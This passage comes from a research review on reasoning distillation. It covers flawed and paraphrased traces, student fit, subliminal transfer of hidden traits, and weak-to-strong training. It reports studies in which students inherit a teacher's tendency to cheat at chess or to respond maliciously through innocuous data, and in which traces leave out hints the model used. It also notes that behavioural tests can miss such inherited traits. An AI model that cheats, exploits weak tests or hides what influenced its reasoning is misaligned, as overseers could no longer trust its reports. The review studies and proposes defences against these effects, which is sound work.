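The starting loss measures how improbable the text is under the student model before training. It hardly changed as the share of flawed reasoning grew, so nonsense in a model's style was about as probable under the student as sound reasoning in that style. Accuracy still fell by 15 points and ended below the untrained model's 12%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that correctness matters when the style stays the same.

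The paraphrasing test instead kept the reasoning and changed the style. Gemma-2-27B-IT reworded the human solutions under instructions to follow the same logical steps. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model did better with these solutions than with the teacher's own traces that reached the right answer. On MBPP, reworded human programs raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 28% to 46%.

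Chandra and colleagues attribute these gains to text that is closer to what the student would write. Their measurement supports this only modestly, because rewording lowered the average perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873. In their printed example, the paraphrase also ends with the final-answer line that the test prompt requires, while the human solution doesn't. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the expected format.

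### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues argue that a student model learns the structure of long reasoning, such as when to check a result or abandon an approach, and that the content of individual steps matters little. They damaged 4,618 traces that had reached the right answer, all from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

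| Training traces | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers instead | 63.1% |
| All reasoning keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

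The fall to 2.7% is hard to reconcile with the idea that content barely matters. Digit frequencies may explain why the fall is so sudden. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so when 70% of digits are replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still favour the right digit. Such scattered errors partly cancel, as random label errors do in reinforcement learning. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the text contains no arithmetic to learn.

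Shuffling also makes a trace invalid when a step ends up using a result that no earlier step has derived. Much of what Li, Cao and colleagues call structure is therefore validity across steps. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the broken pattern too, and more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

Among the milder conditions, shuffling a third of the steps lowered accuracy about as much as randomizing 70% of the digits. The differences between these conditions are uncertain. Most of the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers comes from AIME, where it amounts to three problems out of 30.

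Training on steps from unrelated traces left Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct worse than it was before that training, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapped traces could teach small models to solve mazes. Those small models learned one kind of puzzle from scratch. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve more than half of its test problems, so the training could damage a method that already worked.

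### Text that the student finds improbable

Student fit is how well a trace matches what a particular student model can already write and use. It is usually measured by the average log-probability the student assigns to the trace's tokens. In the distillation loss, a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 contributes 6.9. A few unfamiliar expressions can therefore take up much of the training signal, even if they differ only in style. A student that imitates them imperfectly will also drift into text unlike its training data, and its later steps depend on that text.

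*In Their Own Words* (2025) tests a remedy called reverse speculative decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them, which saves time. Here the large teacher proposes each token, and the small student accepts or rejects it according to its own probabilities. The resulting trace contains few tokens that the student finds very unlikely. The comparison used s1K-1.1, a version of the s1 dataset with traces from R1:

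| Student | Before training | After s1K-1.1 traces | After filtered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.95% | 20.64% | 27.21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.29% | 34.67% | 41.80% |

The teacher's traces did real harm, and the filtered ones produced a small gain. Improbable tokens may not be the only reason for the harm, because R1's traces are also very long. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared models trained on the same kind of data and found that small ones were more likely to repeat themselves, especially after training on long traces. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, repetition accounted for more than 60% of the wrong responses.

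Larger students can also learn less from traces that fit them poorly. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned much better from their own traces than from those of R1, a stronger model, and attributes this to differences in notation, level of abstraction and step size.

### Can the student finish the trace?

Probability is only an indirect measure of fit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test whether the student can use the trace. They show it the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct trace and let it write four continuations from each point. Prefix recovery is the share that reach the right answer:

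$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{4} V\big(y_{1:\lfloor fT \rfloor} \oplus \hat y_{f}^{(k)}\big)$$

*T* is the length of the trace, ⊕ joins the opening to the student's continuation, and *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the student answers correctly once when given a quarter of the trace, twice when given half and four times when given three quarters, its recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

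A correct trace can be much more useful to one student than to another. On the same 1,000 correct traces, recovery averaged 71.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, 85.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 91.9% for the 4-billion-parameter one. On the half classed as "fragile", meaning that the smallest student had a low estimated chance of success with them, recovery rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest.

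Li, Guo and colleagues then asked which students benefit from a richer training signal. They trained students to minimize the reverse KL divergence, *D*_KL(*p* ∥ *q*), where *p* is the student's distribution over the next token and *q* is the teacher's, instead of rewarding only the recorded token. If the next word in a trace is "So" and the student would write "Thus", ordinary fine-tuning pushes it towards "So". Reverse KL lets it use either word if the teacher gives both a high probability.

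| Student | Change on OlympiadBench (mathematics) | Change on HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

These changes are in percentage points relative to the untrained student. In a separate comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, reverse KL gained 15.8 points when the training traces were fragile and 8.8 when they were not. This difference supports the idea that small students need help with traces they can't easily continue. But the main results come from one training seed, and the two largest HumanEval gains are six and four problems out of 164.

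Prefix recovery also depends on both the quality of a trace and the difficulty of its problem. A student that can solve the problem unaided will score well after almost any sensible opening. The untrained student's estimated success and the length of the trace together explained 60% of the variation in recovery. A high score also doesn't mean that a trace will teach much, since a student that always finishes it correctly may have little left to learn.

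### Choosing among correct traces

Selection experiments test more directly whether fit improves training. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, start from the student's mistakes:

1. The student attempts each problem five times. If it usually fails, the program checks whether it keeps giving the same wrong answer or gives different ones.
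2. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, sees a failed attempt and writes five corrections. Its instructions depend on the pattern of failure. For a repeated wrong answer, for example, it has to attack the misconception from several angles.
3. The program discards corrections with wrong answers and keeps the one whose opening the student finds most probable.

With *p* as the sound part of the student's attempt and *c* as the correction that follows it, the score is

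$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|} \log \pi_S(c_i \mid x, p, c_{<i})$$

where π_S is the student and *W* contains the tokens in the first eight sentences of the correction. Later sentences tend to look probable in every candidate, because by then the text has already put the student on the right path.

| Training trace for each problem | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
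| Teacher's solution, written without seeing the student's attempt | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| One correct correction, chosen at random | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| The correct correction with the best score | 79.0% | 80.0% |

The last two rows use the same candidates, all with correct answers, so the gains of 2.4 points and 1.0 point come from the choice among them. Scoring the whole correction instead of its opening gave Llama 77.3%, little better than choosing a candidate at random. The results for the eight-sentence window may be slightly too high, because that length was the best of six tried on the same benchmarks. What the teacher wrote mattered more than the selection. Llama's average fell to 72.9% when the teacher received one generic instruction for every kind of mistake.

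*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects traces by estimating how quickly they would reduce the student's training loss, with a penalty that keeps the selection close to the full range of problems. This method consistently beat other selection methods, and the student learned faster on the chosen traces, which confirmed that the estimate works as intended.

When the teacher builds on the student's own text, it may repeat the student's mistakes. In a study of several languages, *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found that the teacher reached the right answer less often as the student-written opening it had to continue got longer.

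### Familiar text can teach too little

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) show in *Compress-Distill* that the training text with the best fit, meaning the lowest loss, isn't necessarily the best one. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had other models shorten them to between 9% and 21% of their length. They then trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, and every student was most accurate when trained on full traces. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, reached 86.6% with full traces from one teacher, compared with 83.4% and 81.7% with the two shortened versions.

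The full traces also supplied several times as many training tokens, which may account for part of their lead. Another test controls for this by truncating the original traces to the length of the most heavily shortened ones. Training on the truncated traces ended with a lower loss than training on those shortened versions, but usually gave lower accuracy. The truncated traces were easier to predict and often lacked the reasoning that led to the answer.

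Even the smallest student did best with full traces, whereas R1's long traces had harmed Qwen3-0.6B. The datasets may explain the difference, since the 283,000 traces included many from easy problems, while s1K-1.1 contains only a thousand, chosen partly for difficulty. Whether a small student can learn from long traces probably depends on how many it trains on and how hard the problems are.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, tried to combine familiar wording with better content by rewriting the student's own drafts. Their questions require a model to combine facts from several supplied passages. If a draft has the right answer, a second model improves its reasoning. Otherwise, the second model also sees the right answer and repairs the draft to reach it. A frozen copy of the student then reads each version, and the program keeps the one after which the copy gives the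 right answer the highest probability. Qwen3-8B trained on questions from MuSiQue and took tests on both MuSiQue and 2Wiki, a related benchmark:

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own right-answer traces | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| The student's drafts, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| New traces, written without the draft | 55.4% | 48.3% |
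| Rewritten drafts | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training the student on its own traces hardly improved its 2Wiki score, even though no text could fit it better. The second model wrote new traces using the same evidence and answers as the rewritten drafts, but training on them lowered the student's 2Wiki score. Training on the rewritten drafts worked far better than either, which suggests that the student needed both new content and a familiar starting point. On MuSiQue, training on answers alone did nearly as well as training on the rewritten drafts, so the traces mattered mostly for questions from another benchmark.

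### Good training data and faithful records

The distillation loss does not depend on how the teacher produced the text, so the pencil trace with the copied answer would train a student as well as the same trace from a model that did the sum. Faithfulness can affect training only indirectly, for example if faithful traces tend to contain sounder steps.

Several of the best training texts do not record the computation that produced their answers. In *Shape of Thought*, a model paraphrases a person's solution. Reverse speculative decoding produces a trace that neither the teacher nor the student would have written alone. When Li, Shi and colleagues repair a failed draft, the second model starts from the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) held the answers fixed and found that training on traces written afterwards in the style of the student's model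 family gave better results on two programming benchmarks than training on the teacher's own traces.

A trace can be useful for training even if it doesn't show how the teacher reached its answer. Students still learned from QwQ's traces after a program replaced 70% of the digits, though QwQ can't have used the new numbers to reach its answers. Prefix recovery measures what the student can do with a text, so a high score is not evidence about the teacher.

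A faithful trace can also be poor training data. A Countdown trace that ends in a wrong answer may accurately record a failed search, but student models learned much less from such traces than from successful ones. Unfaithful text isn't always useful either, as the deliberately flawed solutions show.

A developer can't judge from a student's improvement whether the teacher's traces were faithful. Summarizing traces makes them worse evidence about the teacher, and so does rewriting them to suit a student.

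## What else does a student pick up from a teacher's traces?

A student can acquire a preference, a skill or a tendency to cheat from a teacher's text even when the text never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in their 2025 paper of that name. It is strongest when teacher and student start as copies of the same model. A short mathematical argument explains why it can happen, but in language models the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Students may also pick up some of the teacher's way of reasoning, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

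### Learning to like owls from numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A program discards every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
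4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the remaining outputs, without the instruction about the animal.
5. The experimenter asks this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues also transferred traits through code and reasoning traces.

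Later experiments compare rates with controls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeats the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher with a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests traits that are harder to produce with a prompt.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
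| Prefers cats | Number sequences | Chose cats in 91.1% of responses | 2.9% after training on an unbiased teacher's numbers |
| Counts letters well | Answers to general instructions | 44.1% of counts right | 26.6% after training on the original model's answers |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such responses | 0.0% with male names |
| Cheats at chess | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on other teachers' numbers |

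The first two students trained only on text. The other two trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which a written trace doesn't contain. In another test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and none for those of a student trained on the words alone.

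Most of these experiments use numbers, but the effect varies with the kind of text. When Li, Ying and colleagues varied the teacher's prompts, students chose cats 90.8% of the time after training on responses to random numbers, 63.1% after responses to random gibberish and 34.3% after responses to medical questions. Reasoning traces probably resemble the medical answers more than the numbers, so the 91.1% is a poor estimate for them. Even so, 34.3% is about ten times the rate without a biased teacher.

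### The first-order argument

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let the teacher differ from them by a small change *d*. Write *z*(θ) for a model's outputs on all the training inputs. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each parameter changes. To first order,

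$$z(\theta_0 + d) - z(\theta_0) \approx J d$$

Suppose the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first gradient step, with learning rate η, is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top \big(z(\theta_0 + d) - z(\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta\, J^\top J d$$

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$d^\top \Delta\theta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

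A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on these outputs. The argument holds even if the outputs are unrelated in meaning to the trait.

The link to behaviour is simplest if the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step on a loss *L*, so that *d* = −ε∇*L*. The student's step then changes *L* by about −(η/ε)‖*Jd*‖², so the student also gets better at the trait, or at least no worse.

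The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters. The gap between their outputs then includes every difference between the starting models, and the student's Jacobian differs from the teacher's, so the inner product can be positive or negative.

Even with a shared start, a positive inner product doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. For example, if a model has two parameters and one output, with *d* = (0.1, 0.3) and *J* = (2, −1), then *Jd* = −0.1, and with η = 1 the student moves by (−0.2, 0.1). The inner product is +0.01, but the first parameter has moved in the opposite direction to *d*. If the trait depended only on that parameter, the student would have moved away from the trait.

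### Many steps and larger changes

The proof covers only the first training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

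The student never trained on a digit, but it classified 55.3% of them correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Its updates were very weakly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 and positive alignment at 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small aligned parts, added up over many steps, therefore caused nearly all of the learning in this experiment.

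The student also had to start with the same parameters as the teacher. In a similar experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, students that did so reached 75.2% accuracy, while students with different starting parameters reached 9.5%.

Zhang and Chen found that transfer can fail even when teacher and student share a starting point. As the teacher moved further from that point, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell, because the linear approximation stopped holding. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals while reading digits correctly, then trained students to match only the teachers' digit outputs. Students with a convolutional network, a common design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. Students with a small fully connected network made the error about 41% as often as their teachers. The part of *d* that caused the confusion had little effect on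 the digit outputs, so *Jd* carried little information about it.

### How fragile is the effect in language models?

Most open-model experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a rank of 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1.

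The effect also depended on testing the student under the system prompt it had trained with. At a rank of 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of responses under that prompt and 12.9% under an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait transfers to the student when all the weights are fine-tuned, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA looks too strong. The teachers in *Subliminal Steering* got their trait from a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction.

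Steering vectors may also explain the ordinary experiments. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed over half of the transferred behaviour. Preferences for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer, and steering for those animals had no effect on the original model either.

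But a single vector doesn't account for everything a student can learn. Dubiński and colleagues optimized one directly for letter counting and reached 48.8% accuracy, while their best student reached 59.8%. On counts above the training range, the vector produced no right answers, while the student got 11.1% right.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but in Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain stochastic gradient descent failed to transfer the trait because a few parameters with very large gradients obscured the signal. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, avoids this problem by rescaling each parameter's updates. *Subliminal Steering* obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, but only after a search for suitable settings. The theorem therefore explains why transfer is possible, but it doesn't reliably predict when transfer will occur in a language model.

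Transfer also takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of it usually use tens of thousands of examples, far more than the thousand or so traces in some successful distillation datasets.

### Does a different base model protect the student?

Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original experiments the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also found much weaker transfer between different models than within one. Blank and colleagues attribute this to different models using different internal directions for the same concept, so that training one model on another's numbers does little to steer it toward its own direction for "owl".

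Ordinary prose may be more likely than numbers to pass traits between different models. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text passed positive feelings about New York City, Stalin and other subjects between model families. Vo and colleagues cite another study in which natural language carried a trait between architectures. Since reasoning traces are mostly prose, a developer can't rely on a different base model alone to prevent this. The risk is still clearest when a developer trains a new version of a model on traces from an earlier version with the same base.

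### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues followed such a chain for ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on filtered numbers it generated, and then used each student's numbers to train the next. Averaged over three chains, the share of responses that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth. The untrained model mentioned owls in none of 300 responses. The exact rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter.

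With the system prompt removed, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. Adding one student's shift to the untrained model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss an inherited trait if it uses a different prompt from the one in training.

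### Removing an inherited trait

A developer who knows which trait to look for can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues measure how far the student has shifted toward a known trait, using the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of answers, and add a penalty when the shift leaves an allowed range. With a malicious teacher, this cut the student's rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

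Weaker measures can delay the transfer without preventing it. Liminal training keeps the student close to the original model at first, then gradually relaxes the constraint. It had worked on small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%, and learning sped up again as the constraint weakened.

An unknown trait is a harder problem. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for it by having one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model on each. They assume that the trait changes every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills vary with the task. If Δ̄ is the average parameter change and *S* is the covariance of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is

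$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 in a trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 in a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly in the skill direction. The variances are 0.005 and 10.67, and the movements in the two directions are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate is almost entirely in the trait direction.

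A developer can then exaggerate the change in this direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. Egan and colleagues report that the method recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. But the method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it corresponds to a trait. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. A tendency to exploit weak tests might break that assumption, because it could raise scores on programming problems.

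### Which sentences the student attends to

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) measured whether a student also picks up part of how its teacher reads a trace. Earlier work had identified "thought anchors", sentences that influence the rest of a trace and the answer unusually strongly. Many of them state a plan or express doubt. Certain attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, repeatedly attend to a few such sentences. Hartman and colleagues scored each sentence by the attention it received through those heads from sentences several steps later.

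They trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model that was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Teacher and student then read the same 128 traces for each benchmark:

| Agreement between teacher and student | MATH, before | MATH, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

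The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives, divided by the number in at least one. The increase means the top fives share roughly half a sentence more, from about 2.5 to 2.9 sentences on MATH and from 1.9 to 2.4 on MMLU.

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's anchors. But most of the agreement between the two models' anchors was there before training, presumably because some sentences stand out to any capable reader. The comparison also lacks a student trained on a different teacher's traces, so the increase in agreement after training could come from practice with long reasoning in general. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

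Their deletion experiments show more directly that these sentences matter for training. Hartman and colleagues removed up to 30 sentences from each trace, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks, and left the final answer intact. The more they removed, the less accurate the students became. They also compared this with random deletions, and they attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of the anchors. This supports the idea that students learn from the sentences that organize a solution, whether or not they learn to attend to those sentences as the teacher does.

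### Biases and silence about them

The cat, French and chess experiments show students inheriting biases, but they don't test whether a student inherits its teacher's habit of leaving influences out of its traces. Ordinary imitation could pass that habit on. If a teacher uses hints without mentioning them and its answers are right, its traces pass a filter that checks only answers, and the student trains on traces that don't mention the hints. Similarly, when a student picks up a bias subliminally, none of its training examples mention that bias.

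Students copy other habits that make a trace misleading. As described earlier, some students whose teachers had seen a worked solution cited a reference solution that wasn't in their own prompt. Students may also learn from their teachers not to acknowledge hints, but the evidence is only suggestive. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints far less often than Qwen3-8B did, but that comparison didn't include R1 or the student before distillation. Giving the same hints to R1 and to the student before and after distillation would show whether distillation had moved the student towards R1's rate.

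## Can a weaker model's reasoning improve a stronger model?

Distillation normally relies on a teacher that is better than the student, but the strongest model has no such teacher. Apart from its own traces, it can learn only from the reasoning of weaker models or of people who can't fully follow its work. Experiments since 2023 show that a weaker model can raise a stronger one's accuracy. In the work on reasoning, though, many of the gains are small, the stronger model seems to learn little that is new from the weaker model's text, and much of the improvement often comes from using known answers.

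### Measuring how much of the gap closes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model ends up more accurate than its supervisor. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

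$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. The PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse.

On language tasks such as judging sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. The supervisors gave only labels or chess moves, without reasoning traces.

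### Copying mistakes or using existing knowledge

The training loss rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's label, right or wrong. With unlimited data, a student could learn to reproduce its supervisor exactly, which would give a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this, since in many cases students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

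Imitation can still succeed if the student already has the ability. A large pretrained model can probably recognize a positive film review, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

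Simple geometry shows how a student can do both. Let *f* be the true answers, *w* the weak labels and *s* the student after training. Suppose the functions the student can learn form a convex set that contains *f*, and training picks the one closest to *w*. Then

$$\|s - f\|^2 \le \|w - f\|^2 - \|s - w\|^2$$

The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least their disagreement. For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the weak labels are at (3, 4), and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The student ends at (3, 0), so its squared error is 9, while the supervisor's is 25. The student copies only the part of the supervisor's error that it can express. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for differences between output distributions and warns against training too long on weak labels.

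Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students might be expected to copy more, since a student flexible enough to reach (3, 4) would copy the whole error. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

### Training on weak traces

A weaker model's reasoning traces may be better training data than its answers alone, since traces with wrong answers often contain sound steps. In an experiment from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a weak DeepSeek model scored 23.8% on MATH, and a stronger one trained on its traces scored 27.2%. When both models answered without reasoning, the stronger model did worse than the weaker one that supervised it (11.4% against 14.6%).

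The weaker model may also have had training that the stronger one lacks. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses small teachers that have learned to write long traces and larger students that haven't. Such a teacher can pass on this way of reasoning even if it solves fewer problems than the student.

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, selected the traces first. Their student, Llama2-70b, saw problems without answers. It attempted each one with four weak traces in its prompt as examples, and a program kept the problems on which it and the weak model gave the same answer. The student then trained on the weak model's traces for those problems, on its own, or on both. With Gemma-2b as the weak model, the results on GSM8K were:

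| Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% |
| Llama2-70b, trained on all of Gemma-2b's traces | 29.0% |
| Llama2-70b, four weak traces in the prompt, no training | 56.5% |
| Llama2-70b, best result with selected traces | 60.1% |

Putting four unchecked examples in the prompt produced most of the improvement over Gemma-2b. This suggests that the weaker model's traces mainly showed the student what to do, and that the student already had most of the necessary mathematical ability.

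A second stage used the weak model's mistakes as negative examples. In one problem, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15, while the student consistently answered 25. Training then made the student less likely to produce the weak model's trace and more likely to produce one of its own. With Llama2-7b as the weak model, this stage raised the student's score by 3.6 points. When both traces in each pair came from the student, the score fell by 0.2 points, so the weak model's mistakes contributed to the gain.

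The method worked much less well on harder problems. On MATH, training on all of Gemma-2b's traces gave a score of 10.0%, below Gemma-2b's own 11.6%. The second stage added at most 2.2 points.

### Choosing which weak answers to trust

Agreement between two models is a crude filter because both can make the same mistake. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to estimate whether the weak teacher's answer is correct, based on the teacher's internal state at the last token it writes. The network learns from problems with known answers and then scores the teacher's answers to other problems.

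For mathematics, it was trained on MATH and then scored answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The student then trained with GRPO on the answers it rated most trustworthy. The teacher in these experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 4.3% of the AIME test problems.

| Answers used to train the student | Qwen3-4B on AIME | Qwen3-8B on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% | 18.9% |
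| Weak answers, without filtering | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Weak answers the teacher was confident in | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Weak answers with high trust scores | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| Correct answers | 22.9% | 27.4% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter student recovered 92.5% of the possible gain over the untrained student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues measure the gain from the teacher's accuracy instead. By that measure the trained student recovered about 95%, but the untrained student already scores 36% because it is much more accurate than its teacher.

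Without a filter, weak answers recovered 72.5% of the gain, so the filter added 2.4 points for one student and 0.6 for the other. Only 69% of the trusted answers were right, but Qwen models can learn mathematics even when many labels are wrong. With GRPO, the student trains on its own attempts, so the weak model supplies answers and a signal about which ones to use, but the student doesn't imitate its reasoning.

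Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of chess puzzles after training on a filtered selection of moves from a teacher that solved 6.9%. It solved 39.9% after training on correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with correct ones, the model solved 43.6%. The filter therefore helped mainly by choosing good training puzzles.

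### Criticizing the strong model's attempts

A weak model might detect a missing condition in an answer it couldn't have produced. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested this without training. The strong model answered, the weak model wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer. On 60 AIME problems, critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 40.0% alone, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

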